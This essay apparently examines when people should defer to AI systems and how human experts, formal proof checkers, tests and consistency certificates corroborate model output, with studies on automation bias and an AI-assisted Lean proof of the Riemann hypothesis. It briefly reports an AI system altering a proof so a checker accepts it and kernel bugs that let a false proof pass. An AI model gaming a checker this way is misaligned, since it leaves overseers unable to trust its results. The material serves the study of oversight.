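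Critics of preemptionism also object to discarding good reasons. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that someone who has reasons for a belief but does not base it on them loses justification. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), finds preemptionism especially problematic when the person and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Another objection concerns absurd verdicts. If a doctor picks up the wrong file and tells a patient that she is recovering well from a hip operation she never had, the patient should obviously not defer. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, explains that on the total evidence view, her own reasons may outweigh what the doctor says. A preemptionist could answer that the doctor is no authority on whether she has had an operation.

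Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users. Lange thinks that preemption is riskier with these systems than with people. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know, and an opaque system gives them no reasons to put in place of their own. On Lange's account, a user should withhold or reconsider deference in four circumstances:

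- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. That default looks like preemptionism with a list of exceptions, so the two views may differ less in practice than in theory. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, goes further, saying that AI expertise seems to require the total evidence view, whether or not human expertise does, because nothing else secures meaningful human control. That may be a good reason for institutions to encourage the view, but it does not show that users who follow it will have more accurate beliefs.

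The dispute also affects the doctor who checks the model. If she replaces her own reasons with its output, she becomes a non-discriminating reflector, and her agreement gives the patient no further evidence. If she adds the output to her own reasons, her verdict may be better than either source's alone, but it already includes the model's contribution. In the worked example, a doctor who combined her own finding with the model's report would put the probability at 45 per cent. A patient who then counted the model's report again would get 88 per cent (in odds, 9/11 × 9 = 81/11). To avoid counting it twice, the patient needs to know what the doctor thought before seeing the model's answer.

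## How well human experts check AI output

A doctor who checks a model's diagnosis usually reads it before reaching her own. Premise 6, that human experts can supply the missing grounds for belief, holds only if they accept a much larger share of the model's correct answers than of its wrong ones. Researchers have studied this by giving doctors and other people AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

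### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence points against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her.

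In experiments that predate the current models, radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions and overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. In another study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They typically found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without the prompts, but only 39 per cent with them.

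Sánchez points out that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures do not measure how much harm automation bias does in a clinic. They may also understate the chance that a radiologist will miss any one error, because someone who rarely sees a system fail has less reason to look for failures.

Faulty AI advice can mislead doctors even when the system explains itself or they have been trained in AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o.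 For about half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether the course helped. The comparison group received good advice, so the trial also doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than at baseline.

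A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and, for each case, a traffic light and a number rating the accuracy of its advice. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

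The ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors' checking improved partly because they had machine guidance on where to look. It is unclear how well this would work outside the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they are prone to make themselves.

Human advice can cause these problems too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A specialist who reads a colleague's diagnosis before examining the patient may therefore also be a poor check on that colleague.

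### Judging before and after seeing the answer

An obvious precaution is for doctors to give their own answer before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's. The cases were written descriptions based on real patients. The 43 physicians who answered first could revise their answers after seeing the analysis, and their average score rose from 75 to 82 per cent. The other 27 saw the analysis first and scored 85 per cent. Overall, neither order did significantly better than the other. The AI alone scored 87 per cent.

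Among the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found the same general pattern among five junior specialists. After reading the AI's advice, each corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of the diagnoses they had initially got wrong, but they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with an incorrect one the AI had suggested.

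Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. But when the model is better than the doctor, anything that makes her follow it more closely will tend to raise her score, including plain deference. Her agreement would then be weak evidence that the model was right in a particular case. A hospital that wants the best average score and a patient who wants a second source may therefore want different procedures.

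The order also affected the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. It had instructions to disregard those answers, but they sometimes influenced it anyway. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. To keep both opinions independent, someone would have to run the AI on the case alone and hide the result until the physician had recorded an answer.

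Human oversight had better results in a trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of the system's responses, many of which they described as mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. When cardiologists oversaw the system, they usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. This is evidence for premise 6, although the 6.5 per cent excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists didn't notice, such as invented findings that seemed plausible to all of them.

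### Trust and the use of evidence

A check also depends on whether people look at the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents the system had used, and then chose either to use its verdict or to do more research.

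The researchers recruited crowdworkers online and paid them £4.50 each, so the results can't show how professional fact-checkers behave. The participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The ratio of these rates is about 2, compared with 9 for the independent expert in the rare-disorder example. Agreement from a checker with a ratio of 2 would have raised the probability of that disorder from 8.3 per cent to only about 16 per cent.

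People who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less often. The correlation was −0.29, so differences in trust accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in reported use. This fits Baier's description of trust as an alternative to vigilance, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the researchers measured trust after the task, when anyone who had read the documents would have discovered that the system was often wrong. Low trust may have led people to check, and checking may also have lowered their trust.

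Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to follow its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.425 across all participants. That figure needs some caution because the paper gives negative correlations for each of the three experimental groups, and it is hard to see how both can be right.

The study is more encouraging about people's willingness to check when checking is easy. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, and 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study that offered links to outside sources, participants clicked on any of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Written explanations seemed to make people check less. Of those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83 per cent opened everything, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that also saw a written explanation.

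### One radiologist and a program instead of two radiologists

Most of these experiments used written cases and had no effect on patients. Breast screening offers evidence from actual care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, or to a procedure that used AI.

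The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which is a ratio of 1.20. The upper limit of 1.18 is just below that threshold. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that the AI procedure reduces interval cancers.

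Other results favoured the AI procedure. It detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for double reading, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Sánchez notes that the trial tested a single system in one national programme and did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

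MASAI therefore gives good grounds for replacing the second radiologist with AI in most examinations, at least with this system and in a programme like Sweden's. It does not show that the second opinion was unnecessary, because the AI took over part of its role, or that the remaining radiologist was unnecessary, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks, so the AI was not an independent second reader. The trial can't separate the benefit of these marks from the benefit of sending the riskiest examinations to two people. In a news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said that the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists.

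*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, read the examinations without seeing the AI's results, and that examinations above a certain AI score went to a discussion among radiologists even if no human reader had flagged them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

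The result for AI alone matters more to the argument for corroboration than anything in MASAI. It suggests that a program can do the initial reading about as well as two specialists. People could still examine the images it flagged, which is much less work than reading every image.

### When the source is better than its checker

In theoretical physics, the best models may already calculate more accurately than the experts who would check them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 of the 50 right for under $3 each on average.

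The researchers had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Anyone who had used the specialists' original solutions to judge Astra's answers would have rejected correct results in favour of incorrect ones.

The experts' solutions were still useful as a check, because disagreements with Astra showed where someone had made a mistake, and further work showed who had made it. This check would not have revealed an error that Astra and an expert shared. Such errors are possible, especially since some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

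Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once under each set of conditions, and they chose well-defined problems whose answers a program could compare with a reference solution. They say that current systems are not good at choosing worthwhile problems or at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Astra's result therefore shows that it is excellent at calculations of this kind, but not that it is a better physicist than the people who set the problems.

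Weaker models made different kinds of mistakes. In a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two of them used formulas from a paper on a five-dimensional spacetime without adapting them. Chandra and colleagues think some of these models' errors would have been obvious to an expert, but they describe the errors of Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, as subtle. If this pattern is general, experts will find a smaller share of errors as models improve, because the errors that are easiest to notice disappear first.

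Medicine has more evidence on what happens when people and better-performing models work together. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) includes three randomised studies that tested doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone:

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about managing five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
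| Naming the right diagnosis among ten possibilities | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The top row shows results from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which some of the 50 physicians had access to GPT-4. GPT-4 hardly helped them, although it did far better on its own. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and got better results, which they attribute to a system designed for collaboration. Their physicians still did not outperform the AI.

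*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it is likely to make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the essay's main support, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The meta-analysis found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

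The essay identifies algorithm aversion as part of the cause. This is the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It is roughly the opposite of automation bias, but the same doctor can show both. She may accept a program's wrong answer when she finds a case difficult and overrule a correct one when she feels sure.

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Two of its authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay itself makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

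John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He may be right, but this doesn't answer the claim about accuracy, because patients can have good reasons to want a doctor present even if she doesn't make the diagnosis more likely to be right.

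### Why a weaker checker can still help

The findings about human-AI teams show that it is usually a mistake to give a less accurate checker the last word, but not that such a checker is useless. Suppose a model and a doctor each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. The model is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. The doctor disagrees with the model in 40 of the 50 cases that the model gets wrong, and in 190 of the 950 that it gets right.

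If the hospital always follows the doctor when she and the model disagree, it corrects 40 of the model's mistakes but introduces 190 new ones, so the final answers are only as accurate as hers. If it always follows the model, consulting her changes nothing. The hospital can instead order a more decisive test whenever the two disagree. That takes 230 tests, and if the test is always right, only 10 of the 1,000 final answers are wrong.

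This reply depends on the doctor's errors being independent of the model's. If she reads the model's answer first and notices only 10 of its 50 mistakes, the other 40 will remain however good the further test is. Automation bias therefore harms this procedure more than her lower accuracy does.

There is some evidence that doctors' and AI models' errors differ enough for each to catch some of the other's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Adding a model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, as did adding a person to a group of models, because people and models made different kinds of errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* analysed Norwegian breast screening data in which the AI had given its highest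 risk score to about 45 per cent of the interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening.

These studies, however, combined or compared separate judgements. In most of the experiments where doctors' supervision added little, the doctors saw the model's answer and decided for themselves what to do with it. Treating these two arrangements as the same may cause much of the disagreement about whether human checking works.

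### What a check costs

Even an accurate and independent check may not be worth the expert's time. The calculations that Astra did for less than $3 would take a leading expert up to a day each. If a physicist can corroborate Astra's answer only by repeating the calculation, the model has saved her no work. She can compare the two results, but if they agree, that supports her answer as much as Astra's.

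Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A formal proof is an extreme case, because a computer can check every step. One TheoPhysEval problem gave the models a curve and asked for an equation that produces it. No model solved the problem, but anyone with a candidate equation could solve it numerically and see whether the curve matched. For most of the other calculations, there is no similarly quick way to check the answer against the question.

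Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the spot a program marks on a mammogram, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested directly. It fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

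The same program can produce some output that is easy to check and some that is hard to check. A radiologist can easily check a mark on a mammogram, but to confirm that an unmarked mammogram shows no cancer, she has to examine the whole image, as she would have done without the program. That may be why the British readers missed so many of the cancers that the AI had not marked.

A model's diagnosis is easier to check than its reassurance that nothing is wrong. If a model tells a patient that she has an underactive thyroid, a blood test can confirm or refute it. But if it tells her that her tiredness is nothing to worry about, a doctor who wants to check has to consider everything that could be causing it. A rule that requires doctors to review only a model's diagnoses would cover the easier checks and leave out the illnesses the model fails to mention.

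### Losing the ability to check

A doctor's accuracy may also change if she works with AI every day. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the endoscopists' clinics introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

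The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. It also covered only a short period, and nobody knows whether the endoscopists would recover their skill after a few weeks without AI. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss. Doctors who practise less may well get worse, but one study with this design is not enough to show by how much.

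If such losses are real, they weaken corroboration, and ordinary results may not show it. A team's score can stay high because the AI is good, even as the doctor gets worse at catching its mistakes. In the example with 1,000 patients, if the doctor's accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent, she would miss 15 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. She would also disagree with the model 320 times instead of 230, so the hospital would order more tests and catch fewer mistakes.

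Skill also seems to protect against automation bias. The very experienced radiologists in the older mammogram study followed wrong suggestions less often than the inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced residents were much less susceptible, although the sample is too small to establish the size of the effect. A doctor who loses skill may therefore become both less accurate and less independent of the AI.

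Future experts may never learn to check AI output. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their calculations would until recently have been good first projects for young researchers, but that supervisors can now assign them only as exercises. A student who lets a model do the exercises may later struggle to tell when a model has got a real calculation wrong.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals evaluate two possible warning signs: how often doctors overrule the AI, and how well they perform without it. A hospital could measure both by having its doctors diagnose a random sample of patients before they see the model's answer. The doctors would still get some practice diagnosing unaided, and the hospital would learn how often they are right on their own and how many of the model's mistakes they would catch. Some of those consultations would take longer.

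## Checks that do not depend on an expert's judgement

The argument for corroboration holds only if human experts alone can supply the missing grounds for belief, which is false at least in mathematics. Similarly, a hospital that measures how many of a model's mistakes its doctors catch assumes that doctors should do the checking.

### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose behaviour reflects how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, so reading it at 50 lines a minute for eight hours a day would take nearly two years.

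The proof is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

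A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement must say what the theorem says. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
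2. The code must compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code must prove that statement and not some other one. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's definition exactly.
4. The proof must be valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. The file was inert, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

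*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared. Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, which also covered a more general result about related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the kernel accepted all 175,187 files and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements, which passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

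Rubinstein checked the long proof with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same company's models. Readers do not have to take Claude's word for the result, because Rubinstein published the scripts so that others can repeat the check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives instructions for anyone with a powerful enough computer. One of the checkers took less than four minutes.

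The checkers can corroborate the claim because their verdict does not depend on how reliable Claude is. Suppose that only one in a hundred of a model's claims were true, and that it found an acceptable proof for one in ten of those. Suppose also that the checkers would accept a proof of one false claim in a million. An accepted proof would then raise the odds that the claim is true from 1 to 99 to about 1,000 to 1:

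1/99 × 0.1/0.000001 ≈ 1,010

If the model found no acceptable proof, the odds would only fall to 1 to 110. An accepted formal proof is therefore very strong evidence for a claim, but a rejected one is hardly any evidence against it.

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted another proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, a draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Its support was more traditional. The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it for months, and Vakil had "great faith in Brian's judgement". Readers had to trust Conrad or read the draft themselves. Vakil asked them to check it quickly and to formalise it.

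People can be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. Two days after the release, KIberblick reported that nobody yet understood Alpöge's proof. Rubinstein has since written a 265-page guide with the help of AI systems, but it leaves thirteen steps as unproved hypotheses.

### What the formal check leaves to people

A computer can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. But the example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles it without an error, although nobody could prove it.

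Some statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, because a mistake often makes a theorem false and therefore unprovable, as in the Fermat example. But a mistake can also make a theorem trivially true, for example by assuming that a number is both above and below 3.

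People can also mistake what a piece of Lean code covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, in around 38 of those the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to get it accepted. The paper finds that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean code can still establish the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

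The checker must also be sound, meaning it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the false proof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had modelled that part on the kernel. Programs can lose their independence this way, as doctors can when they learn from the same textbook.

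Lawrence Paulson, who writes the blog Machine Logic, was sceptical of independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) and wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to help find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

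Lean's developers have since added verified proof checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one of them, con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and a proof of its consistency under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, so the developers made a second version in another programming language. Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

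A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still pass these checks, but only if several checkers, written by different people in different languages, all wrongly accepted it. Mathematicians don't need to trust Claude, but they do rely on the people who wrote the definitions and the checkers, and most will also rely on someone else's report that the checks passed.

### Tests, experiments and sources

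Few claims outside mathematics have formal proofs, but other checks also do not depend on an expert's opinion of the answer. For example, programmers routinely run code on inputs for which they know the correct output. Suppose an AI system writes a program to flag fevers, defined as temperatures of at least 38°C, but the program flags only temperatures above 38°C. It would pass tests at 36, 37, 39 and 40°C but miss a child's fever of exactly 38°C. Passing tests shows that a program works on the inputs tested, but not that it works on other inputs or that the tests match what its users need.

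RealWorld is a sample web application that programmers build in many languages to compare tools. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) defines a correct version as any program that passes two official test suites, one of which clicks through the site in a real browser. By that definition, a version can be correct and still have a security hole that neither suite covers.

Amazon's cloud division uses both proofs and tests to check Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of the software, then run the model and the real code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. The proofs cover every case for the model, but the real code is checked against it only on the inputs tested.

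It also matters who writes the tests. If the system that wrote the fever program also wrote its tests, it could have misread "at least 38" both times. A nurse who knows the definition could write a better test, even without knowing how to program.

An experiment can provide information that neither the model nor any expert had. The patient's blood test is a small experiment, and an abnormal result supports the diagnosis because it could easily have been normal. If she instead skipped the test, started taking thyroid tablets and felt better a month later, her improvement would also fit the diagnosis, but she might have recovered anyway or felt better because she expected to.

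When an experiment confirms a prediction, how much this supports the claim depends on whether the prediction would have failed if the claim were false. The experiment does not establish whether the instruments were properly calibrated or whether the result would hold for other people. For example, a controlled trial can show that a drug helps most patients with a condition without showing that it will help a particular patient.

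One way to check a claim is to trace it to its source. If the model cites a guideline, the patient can look it up to see whether it exists and supports the claim. She still won't know whether the guideline is right, or whether the model omitted a newer one that contradicts it.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that citations alone are not enough. Users must also be able to tell whether a source supports the specific claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge the answer if something is wrong. Marchal and colleagues propose cryptographically signed records of who created a piece of content, with what technology and on whose authority. Such a record could expose a forged guideline but not an error in a genuine one. Marchal and colleagues also warn that governments or companies could use the records for surveillance.

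Some results need more than one kind of check. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extends Alpöge and Claude's method to a wider class of functions. The proof uses three results from earlier papers, and the Lean code covers only the deduction from those results. A reader who wants to be sure of the theorem also has to trace each result to its source and find out how well other mathematicians have checked it.

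### When there is no answer to check against

Many questions that people ask language models can't be settled by a proof, test or experiment. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The paper defines a recommendation's epistemic warrant as the range of circumstances over which the recommendation has support. Nobody can observe this range directly, so the paper estimates it with a "reliance certificate", which records how the model's choice between two options holds up in four tiers of tests.

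| Tier | What the researchers change | Example | Category if the choice first reverses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: they ask ten more times | The same question | No Warrant |
| 1 | The wording but not the decision | Which is worse, a tablet or a laptop? | No Warrant |
| 2 | The context becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The context becomes broader or shifts | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

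A recommendation that survives all four tiers gets Strong Warrant. A reversal is sometimes right, however. If engineering students need software that runs only on laptops, a good adviser would change the recommendation for them, and the user learns from the certificate that she needs to find out whether she is buying for an engineering student.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models and 100 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 25 recommendations with No Warrant and 36 with Strong Warrant, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 81 with No Warrant. The certificate also differed from the models' stated confidence. One question was whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Two models reported 100 per cent confidence in their choice, then reversed it when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

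To test whether the categories are meaningful, Vardi and Sedoc asked 63 people the same 100 questions. For six of the models, people agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was not statistically significant. But agreement among people is a doubtful measure of correctness, because models learn from what people write, so a popular misconception could produce both a stable recommendation and a strong consensus.

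A smaller study, with 40 questions and six models, gives better evidence. Experts wrote or reviewed the questions and set the expected category of each in advance. The models' categories matched theirs exactly 30 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. On the 30 questions for which the experts named a better option, every recommendation that passed tiers 0 and 1 matched the experts' choice. These were mostly business questions that experts thought had an answer, so the result may not hold for more contested ones.

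Karnatak and colleagues are concerned with the user's grounds for relying on an answer, not just its stability. Two people may accept the same correct answer, one because she examined the evidence and the other because it sounded confident. Their framework counts only the first as warranted reliance. Besides being accurate, a system must meet three conditions:

- Epistemic humility: it indicates where its competence ends and what to do about it, and keeps doing so when the user presses for confirmation.
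- Epistemic access: users can inspect, question and contest the basis of an answer.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: it treats users as people who know things, and does not marginalise their knowledge and experience.

The third condition can affect accuracy as well as respect. If the patient says she has lost weight and the system ignores this because most patients with her complaints gain weight, the system has discarded evidence. All three conditions may not always be necessary. Claude's proof would deserve belief even if Claude had boasted about it, because the checkers would reject a faulty proof either way. The framework is more convincing where users have no such check. Karnatak and colleagues present it as a set of principles and do not offer a way to score systems.

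Marchal and colleagues' falsifiability requirement might sometimes make it possible to check a claim that nobody could check before. They want an AI agent to disclose how it reached a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence and when that conclusion would no longer hold. They warn that the reasoning current models write out may be a plausible story about an answer that was already fixed. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how the model works, but less so for the patient. If the model lists a normal hormone result as evidence against its diagnosis, she can get the test, whether or not the model used that criterion to reach its answer.

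### Whether testing the system is corroboration

Corroboration requires a second, independent source, but the reliance certificate draws only on the model itself, questioned in different ways. This is more like cross-examination than a second witness. A contradiction gives the jury good reason to doubt a witness, but a witness who tells a consistent story may still have identified the wrong man.

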